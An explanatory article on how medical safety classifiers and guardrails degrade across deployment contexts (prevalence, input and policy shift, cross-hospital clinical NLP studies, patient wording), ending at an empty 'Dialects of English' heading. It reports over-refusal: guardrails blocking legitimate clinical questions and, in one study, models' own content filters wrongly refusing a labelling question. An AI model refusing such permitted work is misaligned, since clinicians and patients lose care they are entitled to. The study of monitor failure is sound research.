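# How safety classifiers degrade when moved across medical deployment contexts

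## What a health safety classifier does and what can change around it

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels a message, a record or an AI answer as acceptable or not, so that software can block it, flag it or pass it to a person. Hospitals, health companies and counselling services use these classifiers with chat assistants and message systems. Often one organisation builds and tests the classifier and another runs it in a very different setting. For example, a filter that a technology company tested on social media posts may end up screening messages to a diabetes clinic. A classifier's deployment context is the users, text, purpose, language and policy of the place where it runs. When the context changes, the error rates that the developer measured may no longer apply.

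Researchers have studied this loss of performance for two decades in clinical text processing, which uses software to extract facts from medical records. Direct tests of guardrails on health content are much newer, so a good deal of what we can say about guardrails in medicine is inferred from the older systems.

### From text to action

IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, a guide for customers, describes a typical arrangement. The classifier splits a text into sentences and scores each one for how likely it is to contain harmful language. The deployer (the organisation that runs the system) sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and the software flags any sentence whose score reaches it. The software stops flagged user messages from reaching the language model and replaces flagged text in the model's answer with a short notice. A threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 blocks more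 harmful text than one of 0.8 or 0.9, but it also blocks more harmless text.

The organization that deploys a classifier decides what to do with its scores. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harm, and OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has the customer choose either "Block" or "Detect (no action)". A hospital could use the second setting to run a filter for a month without blocking anything and see what it would have stopped.

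Settings with the same name can mean different things. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, low, medium and high describe the classifier's confidence that a text is harmful. Microsoft uses the same words for the severity of the content, and blocks medium and above by default. A remark that is plainly abusive but mild could score high on AWS's scale and low on Microsoft's, so a deployer who changes supplier cannot simply copy the old setting.

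Classifiers also differ in how they are given the policy they apply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two designs. The traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It has to infer the policy from those labels because the written policy is not an input, so changing the policy means retraining it. The newer design takes the written policy as an input each time it judges a text, so the deployer can edit the rules without retraining. It is slower and costs more to run, and OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. For self-harm, OpenAI combines the two by having a small, fast model pick out any text that might be relevant and a reasoning model then review that text.

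### What the filters are for

An input filter screens what users write. *ECHO* (2026), a design for a health assistant that runs on local hardware, checks every message before the language model receives it. Simple pattern rules run first. One rule detects the name of a medication close to a self-harm keyword and brings up the patient's emergency contacts. Requests unrelated to health get a brief refusal. A trained classifier then checks the messages that the rules let through, because a clinically dangerous question may contain no alarming words.

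An output filter screens the AI's answers. In medicine, this is harder than spotting abuse because a polite, fluent answer can still be wrong. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a guardrail built for medical answers, gives the example of an AI that attributes one enzyme's value to another when answering from a laboratory report. The wording is inoffensive, so the filter can find the error only by comparing the answer with the original report.

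A crisis detector identifies people who may be in danger and escalates their cases to a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one example. Automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify a friend or relative they have nominated, and trained staff review the situation. If the staff share the concern, the contact receives a short alert that includes none of the conversation. The company aims to finish the review in under an hour. Blocking the user's message would defeat the purpose, because the service uses that message as evidence that someone needs help.

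Filters that remove patient identifiers protect privacy. IBM offers a general version that detects details such as phone numbers and email addresses, with a threshold of 0.8 that customers cannot change. A clinic's filter would also need to detect names, record numbers and dates of birth. A missed identifier may reveal who the patient is. The filter can also damage the record by removing too much, for instance if it mistakes "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname and deletes it.

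### How to count the errors

Suppose a counselling service receives 200 messages in a day, and 40 of them disclose a plan for suicide. The classifier flags 32 of those 40 and 18 of the other 160, for a total of 50.

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of truly harmful or urgent cases that the classifier flags. Here it is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Eight people with a plan went unnoticed.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of acceptable cases that the classifier wrongly flags: 18 out of 160, or about 11%. Medical papers often give its complement, specificity, which here is 89%.
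- **Precision**, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful or urgent: 32 out of 50, or 64%. A counsellor who opens a flagged message will find a real disclosure about two times in three.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives a convenient form of it: twice the true flags, divided by twice the true flags plus the false flags plus the missed cases. For the counselling service that is 64/90, or 0.71. The messages that the classifier correctly left alone do not enter into it.

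Moving a safety classifier's threshold trades sensitivity against the false-positive rate, and no setting eliminates both missed cases and false positives. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate the same trade-off with a blood-test measure for prostate cancer. At one cut-off, it finds 98% of significant cancers but wrongly flags 84% of men without one. A cut-off nearly twice as high lowers the false-positive rate to 43%, but also lowers sensitivity to 72%.

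A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often messages turn out to be positive, so that about 30% of the messages it scores at 0.3 are positive. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that a model can rank patients well by risk and still overestimate every patient's risk. This matters to anyone who reads a score as a probability. For example, a clinic might have a nurse call back every patient whose score indicates at least a one-in-five chance of an emergency. If the scores are too high, the nurse will call many patients whose real chance is far lower.

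### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was built or tested on and the data it now receives. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, groups shifts by which part of the statistics changes. Here, $X$ is the text and $Y$ is its correct label.

In **input shift**, also called covariate shift, the distribution of texts, $P(X)$, changes while the correct label for any given text, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Doctors' notes used for training might include "pt endorses SI", shorthand for a patient who reports suicidal thoughts, while a patient might make the same disclosure on a portal as "i just dont want to wake up tmrw". Both texts are urgent in either setting. A classifier trained on the notes can still fail on the portal because it learned only an approximation of the correct rule, and that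 approximation is likely to be poor for kinds of text that were scarce in training. Test data can also differ widely from clinical text. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists tweets, Reddit comments and posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront among the data used to test its moderation model, and nothing on the list resembles a discharge summary.

**Prevalence shift**, or label shift, means that the share of harmful or urgent cases changes, $P(Y)$, while the cases themselves look the same, $P(X \mid Y)$. A service might take a classifier from a crisis line, where many messages are urgent, to a portal where people mostly book appointments. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate should both survive this move, since each describes what happens within one class of message. Precision does not survive, because it mixes the two classes:

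$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and give it 10,000 messages in each place.

| | 10% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 1,000 | 10 |
| True flags | 900 | 9 |
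| Missed | 100 | 1 |
| Other messages | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| False flags | 450 | about 500 |
| Precision | 67% | about 2% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

At the first service, two in three flagged messages are urgent. At the second, staff read more than 500 flagged messages to find nine urgent ones. The classifier is the same, but its F1 has dropped from respectable to nearly zero, which is a reason to distrust any F1 figure reported without the prevalence in the test data. To get back to 67% precision on the portal at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, from 5% to about 0.045%. A prevalence as low as the portal's is plausible for a general service. OpenAI, for example, describes the situations that its Trusted Contact feature is meant for as rare.

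A move in the opposite direction raises precision from 2% to 67%, which makes the classifier look much better, but it also raises the number of urgent messages missed from one to 100.

Prevalence shift also worsens calibration. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At a hospital where 20% have it, the model may underestimate the risk. A deployer who knows the new prevalence can correct the scores for it. As a caveat to the textbook picture, Monaghan and colleagues mention in passing that differences between populations can also change sensitivity and specificity. The few urgent messages on an appointment portal may also be vaguer than those on a crisis line, in which case prevalence shift and input shift occur together.

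**Policy shift** is a form of concept shift in which the correct label for the same text changes because the users, the purpose or the rules differ, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, a poisons specialist who asks "What blood level of this drug is toxic?" needs the answer at once. In Britain, such specialists work for the National Poisons Information Service (NPIS). According to NPIS's *TOXBASE*, the service's database holds more than 21,000 entries on poisonous substances for health professionals and is not open to the public. Edinburgh Clinical Toxicology's *Toxicology in Edinburgh* directs the public to the 111 telephone line instead. A guardrail on a tool for poisons specialists should let the question through. On an anonymous public chatbot, a sensible policy might withhold the figure, ask whether anyone has taken the drug and give the number of an urgent advice line, since the person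 asking could be a worried parent or could be planning an overdose. Because the question is worded identically in both places, a classifier that sees only the text cannot produce both labels.

Ordinary product settings have the same problem. Microsoft grades self-harm content on four levels and rates a person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice as "low", below the default blocking level. That is reasonable for a general assistant, because shutting out someone who is asking for help would be cruel. But a counselling service that used the same cut-off to alert its staff would miss these people, whom it exists to serve. Priorities can also differ between care settings. *GrandGuard* (2026), a paper on chatbots for elderly people, gives the hypothetical example of an assisted-living facility that wants strict rules on financial decisions and a family caregiver who cares more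 about falls and medication.

Whether a change counts as policy shift depends partly on the classifier's input. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *MedGuardBench* that 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with impaired kidneys or on the blood thinner warfarin. If a classifier receives only the prescription, the same text can require different labels for different patients. Adding the patient's record resolves this contradiction, because the two cases become different texts under a single rule. However, some of the missing facts are not in any patient record. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* makes judgements of compliance depend on the jurisdiction, the professional role, the institution's requirements and the version of the policy in force. A deployer has to supply these facts or choose a classifier whose built-in assumptions match them.

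### Missed danger and blocked care

When a classifier misses danger, the harm falls first on patients, but also on their families. Nobody may escalate a message from someone in crisis, or a patient may follow a wrong dose that the output filter let through. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity.

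Safety classifiers can block care for people who have good reasons to use alarming words. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), on safety filters for clinical agents, observes that legitimate clinical terms often overlap with lists of harmful ones. A nurse asking about an overdose may lose a few minutes to a refusal. A teenager asking about contraception, or a person in recovery asking how to look after a self-inflicted wound, may feel judged by the refusal and not ask again.

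A false flag from a crisis detector does a different kind of damage. Strangers read a private conversation, and if they also misjudge it, a friend or relative gets a frightening message for no reason. Staff lose time, and when only nine of 500 flags are real cases, they may well start to skim.

Deployers are likely to hear more about wrongly refused questions than about missed messages, because a clinician can complain as soon as the filter refuses a question. A missed message leaves no flag in the log, so the service may find out only if someone reviews a sample of unflagged messages or the patient comes to harm.

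## Clinical text models moved between hospitals and note types

Like guardrails, older clinical text programs label a text or some of its words, such as by marking whether a note describes a disease or which words would identify the patient. When a program moves from one hospital to another, researchers can label notes from both by hand and compare the program's scores, so this work measures how much performance drops after a move.

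### A problem that looked solved

Doctors' notes often mention symptoms and diseases that the patient does not have, so a program that searches notes for "wheezing" has to tell "wheezing" from "no wheezing", a task called negation detection. NegEx, a 2001 program, does this with simple rules that look for words such as "no" near a medical term. By 2014 developers had published several systems with F1 scores above 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, and many in the field considered negation a solved problem.

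*Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) tested that belief on four collections of text that different projects had labelled by hand. SHARP holds radiology and breast cancer notes from two health systems. The i2b2 collection consists mostly of discharge summaries from three others. MiPACQ mixes hospital notes with encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions. The NegEx test set comes from 120 reports at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Wu and colleagues ran the NegEx rules unchanged on all four, then trained their own classifier on each collection and tested it on the others. The table gives the F1 scores.

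| Tested on | NegEx rules | Classifier trained on one other collection | Classifier trained on all three others | Classifier trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx test set | 95.3 | 59.3 to 95.4 | 69.9 | no separate training notes |
| i2b2 | 82.1 | 80.7 to 82.6 | 83.9 | 93.6 |
| SHARP | 62.3 | 58.6 to 74.7 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| MiPACQ | 71.3 | 61.2 to 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |

The NegEx rules scored 95.3 on their developers' test set and 62.3 on SHARP. The trained classifier scored 93.5 on SHARP when its training data included other SHARP notes, but only 58.6 to 79.0 when it didn't. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because SHARP's test notes contain just 48 negated terms, so one extra miss lowers sensitivity by two points. The i2b2 comparison is probably more reliable because its test notes contain 3,609 negated terms. On those notes, the best classifier trained on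 other data scored about ten points lower than the one trained on i2b2.

A low score on a new dataset does not by itself show that the move caused it, because the text may be hard for any classifier. MiPACQ was hard even for the classifier trained on it, which scored only 73.6, and a classifier trained on i2b2 did about as well.

Adding more training notes from elsewhere did little to help. When Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on growing shares of the i2b2 notes, its score on other i2b2 notes rose throughout, but its scores on SHARP and MiPACQ levelled off after about 20% of the data. Pooling collections could even lower scores. A classifier trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4 on the NegEx test set, while one trained on all three outside collections scored 69.9. The classifier trained on i2b2 alone may have done so well because both i2b2 and the NegEx test set include reports from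 Pittsburgh.

### Patient identifiers at a second hospital

De-identification software removes patient identifiers from notes, as a privacy filter does for an AI system, so here the older research is directly relevant to guardrails.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, trained a neural network on notes from Partners HealthCare in Boston and tested it on 200 notes from University of Florida (UF) Health. They first adjusted the labels so that the same things counted as identifiers at both hospital systems. Strict F1 fell from 0.955 on held-out Partners notes to 0.857 on the UF notes, and strict sensitivity fell from 0.940 to 0.827.

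Strict scoring counts an identifier as found only if the model marks exactly the right words and puts them in the right category. Some strict misses are therefore harmless, because the model sometimes mistook an account number for a phone number but would have removed it either way. Relaxed scoring is more lenient about where an identifier begins and ends, but sensitivity still fell from 0.950 to 0.865 by that measure.

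The Florida test notes contained 3,200 identifiers. At a sensitivity of 0.865, the model missed about 430 of them, or roughly two per note. At the Partners rate, it would have missed about 160. More than half of the identifiers were dates, and a missed date rarely identifies anyone. A missed surname can, and it then links the patient to every diagnosis and test result in the note, even if the model removed every other identifier. Such a miss is also hard to notice, because a note with one name left in it looks much like a clean one.

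Yang and colleagues then adapted the model to Florida by training it further on 233 local notes (fine-tuning) and adding dictionaries of names and places, as well as information about word forms. Strict F1 rose to 0.929. Most of the gain came from the local notes. With these two additions but no Florida notes, the model reached 0.874, while a model with the same additions trained only on the Florida notes reached 0.920. Even the adapted model found barely half of the institution names by the strict measure.

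### Where the errors come from

A classifier learns whatever clues separate the classes in its training notes. Some of those clues are common to medical language in general and others are specific to how one hospital writes its notes, but training gives the model no way to distinguish them. At the next hospital, the local clues may be missing or may mean something else.

Abbreviations are the simplest case. In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020) trained models on one collection of notes and tested them on others. A model trained on the records of patients with diabetes found 76.6% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes. Of the 441 it missed, 272 were locations, mainly names such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit) and "cath lab". The ward initials never appeared in the training notes. When locations were excluded,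 the model found 89.1% of the remaining identifiers.

Templates can cause more errors even when the errors are less varied. Another of their models, trained on discharge summaries, found only 65.7% of the identifiers in radiology reports from the same hospital. It missed 597, and 577 of those were the seven-digit record number at the top of each report. When Hartman and colleagues added a rule for that number, sensitivity rose to 99.4%. The original score alone could not show whether the model failed on radiology reports in general or on one line of the template.

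Section structure matters because the same words can mean different things in different parts of a note. Han, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, took rules that the Mayo Clinic had written for hip replacement notes and ran them at the University of Michigan. The rules recorded, among other things, whether the surgeon had reached the hip from the front or the back. In one note, the section on the reasons for surgery said that the surgeon had offered both approaches and that the patient preferred the front, but the program recorded the back. Giving priority to the sections that describe the operation reduced such errors, but those sections have different headings at different hospitals, so someone has to redo the list of headings at each site.

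Sometimes a program is run on the wrong documents. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network of American health systems shared six programs for finding patients with particular conditions. Hospitals categorize their notes differently, and the teams found it hard to identify equivalent notes at each site. The paper attributes the variation in performance mainly to differences between clinical documents. The program for patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did worse at the second site, possibly because of how it used counts of features in the record. Such counts depend partly on how much a hospital's staff write. For example, copying a phrase from note to note raises the count even if the patient's condition hasn't changed.

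Case mix and the purpose of a note also affect its language. In three of Wu and colleagues' collections, "denies" was a useful sign of negation, as in "patient denies chest pain". It was almost no use in SHARP, because radiologists do not usually report conversations with patients and the breast cancer notes contained only one example, of a patient denying smoking. A classifier trained on SHARP therefore had almost no chance to learn one of the most common ways doctors record that a symptom is absent.

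A change of medical specialty can have the same effect inside one hospital. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) used sentences from the intensive care records of a Boston hospital. Models had to judge whether the patient had the cancer, heart or lung diagnosis mentioned in each sentence. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork. Mean AUC was 0.92 when the training and test sentences came from the same specialties, 0.87 when the specialties partly overlapped and 0.83 when they were different. The models did worse as the test sentences became less similar to the training sentences, but similarity explained only about a third of the variation for clear diagnoses and none of it for uncertain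 ones. A deployer could use a similarity score as an early warning but would still need to test the model.

A clinical text model moved between hospitals can lose more accuracy on some kinds of fact than on others. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, moved the model CancerBERT from the University of Minnesota to the Mayo Clinic. CancerBERT is built on BERT, an earlier kind of language model that needs labelled examples for each task. It extracted eight kinds of fact about breast tumours and scored an F1 of 0.864 on the Mayo notes, compared with 0.932 for a version trained at Mayo. Fine-tuning the Minnesota model on Mayo notes raised its score to 0.925. The transferred model scored 0.942 on hormone receptors, which doctors name with a few fixed terms, compared with 0.993 for the local model. On tumour size, which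 doctors write in hundreds of ways, it scored 0.745, compared with 0.862 for the local model.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on having seen particular words before. They replaced the tumour terms in the Minnesota test notes with terms that occurred only at Mayo, and left the surrounding text unchanged. On the altered notes, CancerBERT had an F1 of 0.616 and an older type of neural network had 0.210. Random replacement produces some sentences that no doctor would write, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Still, a model that had learned to use context would depend less on familiar words.

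### When the right answer has changed

Part of the loss in these studies comes from differences in labelling rules, a small-scale form of policy shift. The i2b2 rules treat "afebrile" ("without fever") as a negated term, but the other three collections do not, because they require a separate word such as "no". A classifier trained on i2b2 can mark "afebrile" as negated, be right about the patient and still be scored as wrong on SHARP. Words and abbreviations with built-in negation made up 8.3% of the negated terms in i2b2, enough to affect scores.

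Applying the same labeling rules in both places separates the two kinds of loss. Yang and colleagues did this by adjusting their labels, Zhou and colleagues by giving the Mayo annotators the guideline from Minnesota, and Khambete and colleagues by having the same two doctors label all three specialties. Performance still fell in every case, with strict F1 dropping by about 0.10 in Florida, CancerBERT ending up 0.07 behind the local model, and AUC falling by 0.09 between specialties. Shared rules do not guarantee identical labels, and annotators agreed less at Mayo than in Minnesota, but differences in the rules cannot account for most of these losses. The negation study supports this conclusion, because classifiers transferred poorly between SHARP and MiPACQ even though the two have similar guidelines.

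Pooling outside collections sometimes hurt Wu and colleagues' classifier, but Khambete and colleagues found that models trained on more specialties did better on every test set, even though the amount of training data stayed about the same. Consistent labels may also explain this difference, since only Khambete and colleagues' pooled data all followed one definition of the right answer.

Unrealistic names in training data can also lower a model's scores. The makers of research collections replace real names with invented ones to protect patients, and one of the sets that Hartman and colleagues used contains names such as "FREIERMFETHBREUN". Models trained on that set found between 54% and 86% of the names in other collections, while models trained on more realistic data found over 92%. The lower scores come from how the data was prepared, so they are weak evidence of differences between hospitals.

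### Moves that cost little

Performance does not always fall when a model moves to another hospital. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained a model at the Cleveland Clinic's main campus to extract procedures from heart surgeons' operation notes for a national registry. Without retraining, its F1 scores were 0.887 and 0.924 at two satellite hospitals, compared with 0.886 at the main campus. The satellites had a different mix of operations and some surgeons of their own. However, they belong to the same health system as the main campus, the notes were all one type of document, and the registry's procedure definitions are the same for every hospital.

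The comparison also covers only procedures that appear in more than 5% of cases. For rarer ones, the model's average F1 was about 0.30 at the main campus, and Lee and colleagues did not test them at the satellites. This limits how much reassurance the study offers about guardrails, because the cases they are meant to catch are usually rare.

The model's performance varied more between time periods than between locations. Lee and colleagues tested it on each version of the registry after training it on the others. Area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.63 for the oldest version and about 0.97 or higher for the rest. They attribute the difference to changes in surgery, such as the arrival of valve replacement by catheter, and to a change in the registry, which had begun to count operations on the root of the aorta separately from those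 on the valve.

The Mayo rules for hip replacement notes also worked well in Michigan. Before any adaptation, they identified the surgical approach correctly in 96.6% of cases (99.2% at Mayo) and the method of fixing the joint in 95.7% (90.7% at Mayo). Han and colleagues explain that surgeons at different hospitals use the same few words for approaches and fixation methods. The fixation figure makes the rules look a little better than they are, because about 88% of the Michigan test cases had an uncemented joint, and a program that always answered "uncemented" would have scored 88%. The rules identified 23 of the 30 cases with one cemented and one uncemented part.

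Han and colleagues then ran the rules on notes from keyhole surgery on the hip, which uses none of the surgical approaches the rules were written to detect. The program still reported an approach in 58 of 523 cases. The notes mentioned a type of operating table and parts of the anatomy that would have been good clues to the approach in a hip replacement. A program that still works at a hospital several hundred miles away can therefore fail on notes from a different operation nearby.

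In each successful move, the program looked for a narrow set of facts in one kind of document, and the people writing those documents shared a vocabulary. Hartman and colleagues saw the same pattern with a model trained on discharge summaries. It found 99.7% of identifiers in heart ultrasound reports, and nearly nine in ten of those identifiers were dates.

### Has the gap narrowed with large language models?

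The older systems were trained on little text beyond their training notes. Large language models are trained on far more, so unfamiliar abbreviations or headings might cause them fewer errors. Recent results partly support this, but the performance gap between settings has not closed.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (2026) compares how well old and new models assign diagnosis codes to hospital records. The researchers tested the models in live use at one hospital (KMUH) and on past records from another (TMMH), which had a different writing style and filled in different sections of the record. They did not retrain the models between the two tests. BERT's F1 across all codes was 0.421 at KMUH and 0.115 at TMMH. BioMistral, a medical large language model, scored 0.754 and 0.620.

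BioMistral kept about four-fifths of its score when moved between hospitals and BERT kept about a quarter, but BERT was a weak model for this task to begin with, so the comparison is limited evidence of progress. PLM-ICD, a specialised coding model that is not a large language model in the current sense, fell from 0.678 to 0.573, a loss of 0.105 that is slightly smaller than BioMistral's 0.134. On this evidence, the large models perform better at both hospitals, but it is much less clear that they lose less performance when moved between them.

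*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, a general language model, to identify patients' other illnesses in records from a sleep and neurology centre in Bern. Its F1, averaged over the conditions, was 0.92 in Bern and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a widely used research collection from Boston. Doctors in Bern often list a stroke patient's other conditions together in a section on risk factors instead of recording each as a separate diagnosis, and the researchers say this habit may have shaped the model.

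These losses, of 0.04 and 0.13, fall on either side of the 0.07 and 0.10 that Zhou and Yang and their colleagues found with older models. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and two studies are too few for a firm conclusion. The Boston figure may also be too high. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may have trained some models on the MIMIC-IV notes, because the collection is available to researchers. If this model was one of them, the second hospital was not entirely new to it.

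### From clinical notes to guardrails

The expectation that guardrails will lose performance rests largely on analogy. A guardrail trained on labelled examples learns which features of a text go with a label, as Wu and colleagues' negation software did, and this process is the same whether the label is "negated" or "harmful". The changes that caused problems in clinical notes, such as new abbreviations, templates and definitions, also occur when a guardrail moves from a general chat service to a hospital. Some guardrails must also handle negation itself. A filter that looks for suicide risk in medical records has to interpret "denies suicidal thoughts" as meaning that the patient reported none.

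The analogy is imperfect because most of the clinical programs looked for facts that a doctor had written down, whereas a guardrail often has to judge what someone intends or what an answer might lead a reader to do. People disagree more about such judgements, so differences in policy probably matter more for guardrails than they did for "afebrile". The programs also read notes by professionals, while many guardrails read messages from patients. The studies draw on few sources. Several use i2b2 or MIMIC notes, much of that text comes from Boston hospitals, and almost all of the hospitals are American. The results show that losses of five to ten points are common and that much larger ones happen, but a deployer cannot use them to predict the loss for a particular guardrail.

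A more basic objection is that modern guardrails may not belong in this family. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that the usual expectation of decline comes from models that developers fitted to one task in one population. Any move takes such a model away from the setting it was fitted to. A general language model was not trained for a specific clinical task in a specific group of patients, so most medical text is unfamiliar to it in this sense, including the text at the first hospital that uses it. There is therefore no particular reason to expect worse performance at the second hospital.

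To test this argument properly, researchers would have to run a general model, not adapted to either hospital, on the same type of note in both, with the same people assigning the labels. The studies of coding and of patients in Bern do not qualify because their models had learned the task from labelled records. Mukherjee and colleagues come closer. They gave 46 general models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen families 380 notes from two American hospitals and asked whether each patient had each of 29 conditions, using the same instructions throughout and no local training. After allowing for other factors, they found that the freely downloadable models' precision did not differ significantly between the two sets of notes, as Kellogg and colleagues would predict.

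It is still weak support. One hospital supplied admission notes and the other discharge notes, and a different person labelled each set, so a difference in the notes or the labelling could have cancelled out a real difference between the hospitals. Mukherjee and colleagues also pooled the two hospitals' data for their main results. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

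The study also shows that a model not tied to any one hospital may perform equally well across hospitals and still not be accurate enough. The best models reached an F1 of about 72 out of 100 on the pooled notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest, missed about a third of the conditions that the human readers had found. A few answers were missing only because the models' own content filters had wrongly blocked the question.

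Kellogg and colleagues expect the performance of general models to vary between populations in ways that are hard to predict, and they name the model's instructions and the setting in which it runs among the causes. On their argument, a deployer can no longer assume that a model will perform worse at the next site, but still has no grounds for assuming that it will perform as well.

How far the argument applies to guardrails depends on how the developer built them. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled messages has a home setting, the one those messages came from, so the evidence from clinical notes applies to it fairly directly. A general model that reads a written policy each time it judges a text is closer to what Kellogg and colleagues have in mind. But someone still wrote that policy for certain users and chose the threshold or the wording of the instructions after testing them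 on certain texts. Those choices can fit one setting too closely even if the model does not.

Case mix can also change a general model's results without any overfitting. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the Llama models had an average F1 of 77 for high blood pressure and 12 for drug abuse. Only nine of the 380 patients had a record of drug abuse, so the lower figure is imprecise, and F1 tends to be low for rare conditions. But if the models are also worse at recognising drug abuse in a note, an addiction clinic would get worse results than a heart clinic from the same model.

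## Dialects, languages and patients' own wording

Patients do not share the training and vocabulary of the doctors and nurses who write hospital notes. Their wording depends on where they grew up, which languages they speak and how upset they are. If a classifier handles some of this wording badly, its errors mainly affect the people who write that way, and those errors may not show in an average score.

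No published study appears to have tested a health guardrail across dialects of the same language. The closest evidence comes from general safety classifiers, medical AI systems that are not guardrails, and one test in African languages that includes health conversations.

### How wording causes errors

A classifier that has seen few figurative or indirect messages will tend to rely on individual words. It may flag "This cough is killing me", which is harmless, and miss "I'm ready to go and be with my mum", which may disclose a plan for suicide if the speaker's mother has died. This leads to more false flags for people who use strong words in everyday speech and more misses for people who talk about distress indirectly. If a deployer raises the threshold to reduce the false flags, the classifier will miss even more of the indirect messages.

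Patients also misspell words, use slang and describe symptoms vaguely. According to *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), large language models handle such wording better than older software did because they were trained on forums and other informal text, but they can still misread unusual slang and rare dialect phrases. Rewording sometimes has only a small effect. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of two older models from 98–99% to 94–95%.

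Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, found larger effects when they compared five language models with physicians on triage. Both groups decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone, or needed a test or referral. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite cases to sound more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant, while keeping the medical facts. GPT-4o's accuracy was 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, and fell by 10 points on the colloquial versions. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16 points on them. MedGemma-27B, initially the least accurate model, never lost more than four points.

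Some rewrites might have changed the clinical meaning of a case, which would have justified a different answer from the models. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, including some that changed the patient's gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The study tested older models on triage, and its colloquial versions were machine-written. But a crisis detector also has to judge urgency from a patient's own words, so it could plausibly make similar errors.

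Speech adds another source of error. Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that phone patients. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, its researchers Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent reasoning errors begin with a misheard medication or a swapped digit. They report error rates for medical speech of 12.8% with GPT-4o and 7.3% with the company's own system. If the software transcribes "I can't go on" as "I can go on", a guardrail that reads the transcript receives a reassuring sentence and cannot correct the error.

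Patients may also mix languages within a sentence. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of Hindi-English text, gives an example with most of the Hindi in Latin letters and the English words "office" and "traffic" in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Mixed Hindi and English, often called Hinglish, has no standard spelling, and *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) describes it as particularly neglected in tests of AI bias and safety.

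A supplier's list of supported languages may not show which ways of writing them a classifier was trained on. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail for 46 languages whose training data includes English examples translated by machine. The instructions for Hindi translation required Devanagari and ruled out Hinglish in Latin letters. A clinic in Delhi could see "Hindi" on the list and still get a filter with little training on what its patients type. Test data is scarce too. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses Hindi-English questions and answers made by replacing Hindi words with English ones from a dictionary, because natural examples could not be obtained.

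### Dialects of English

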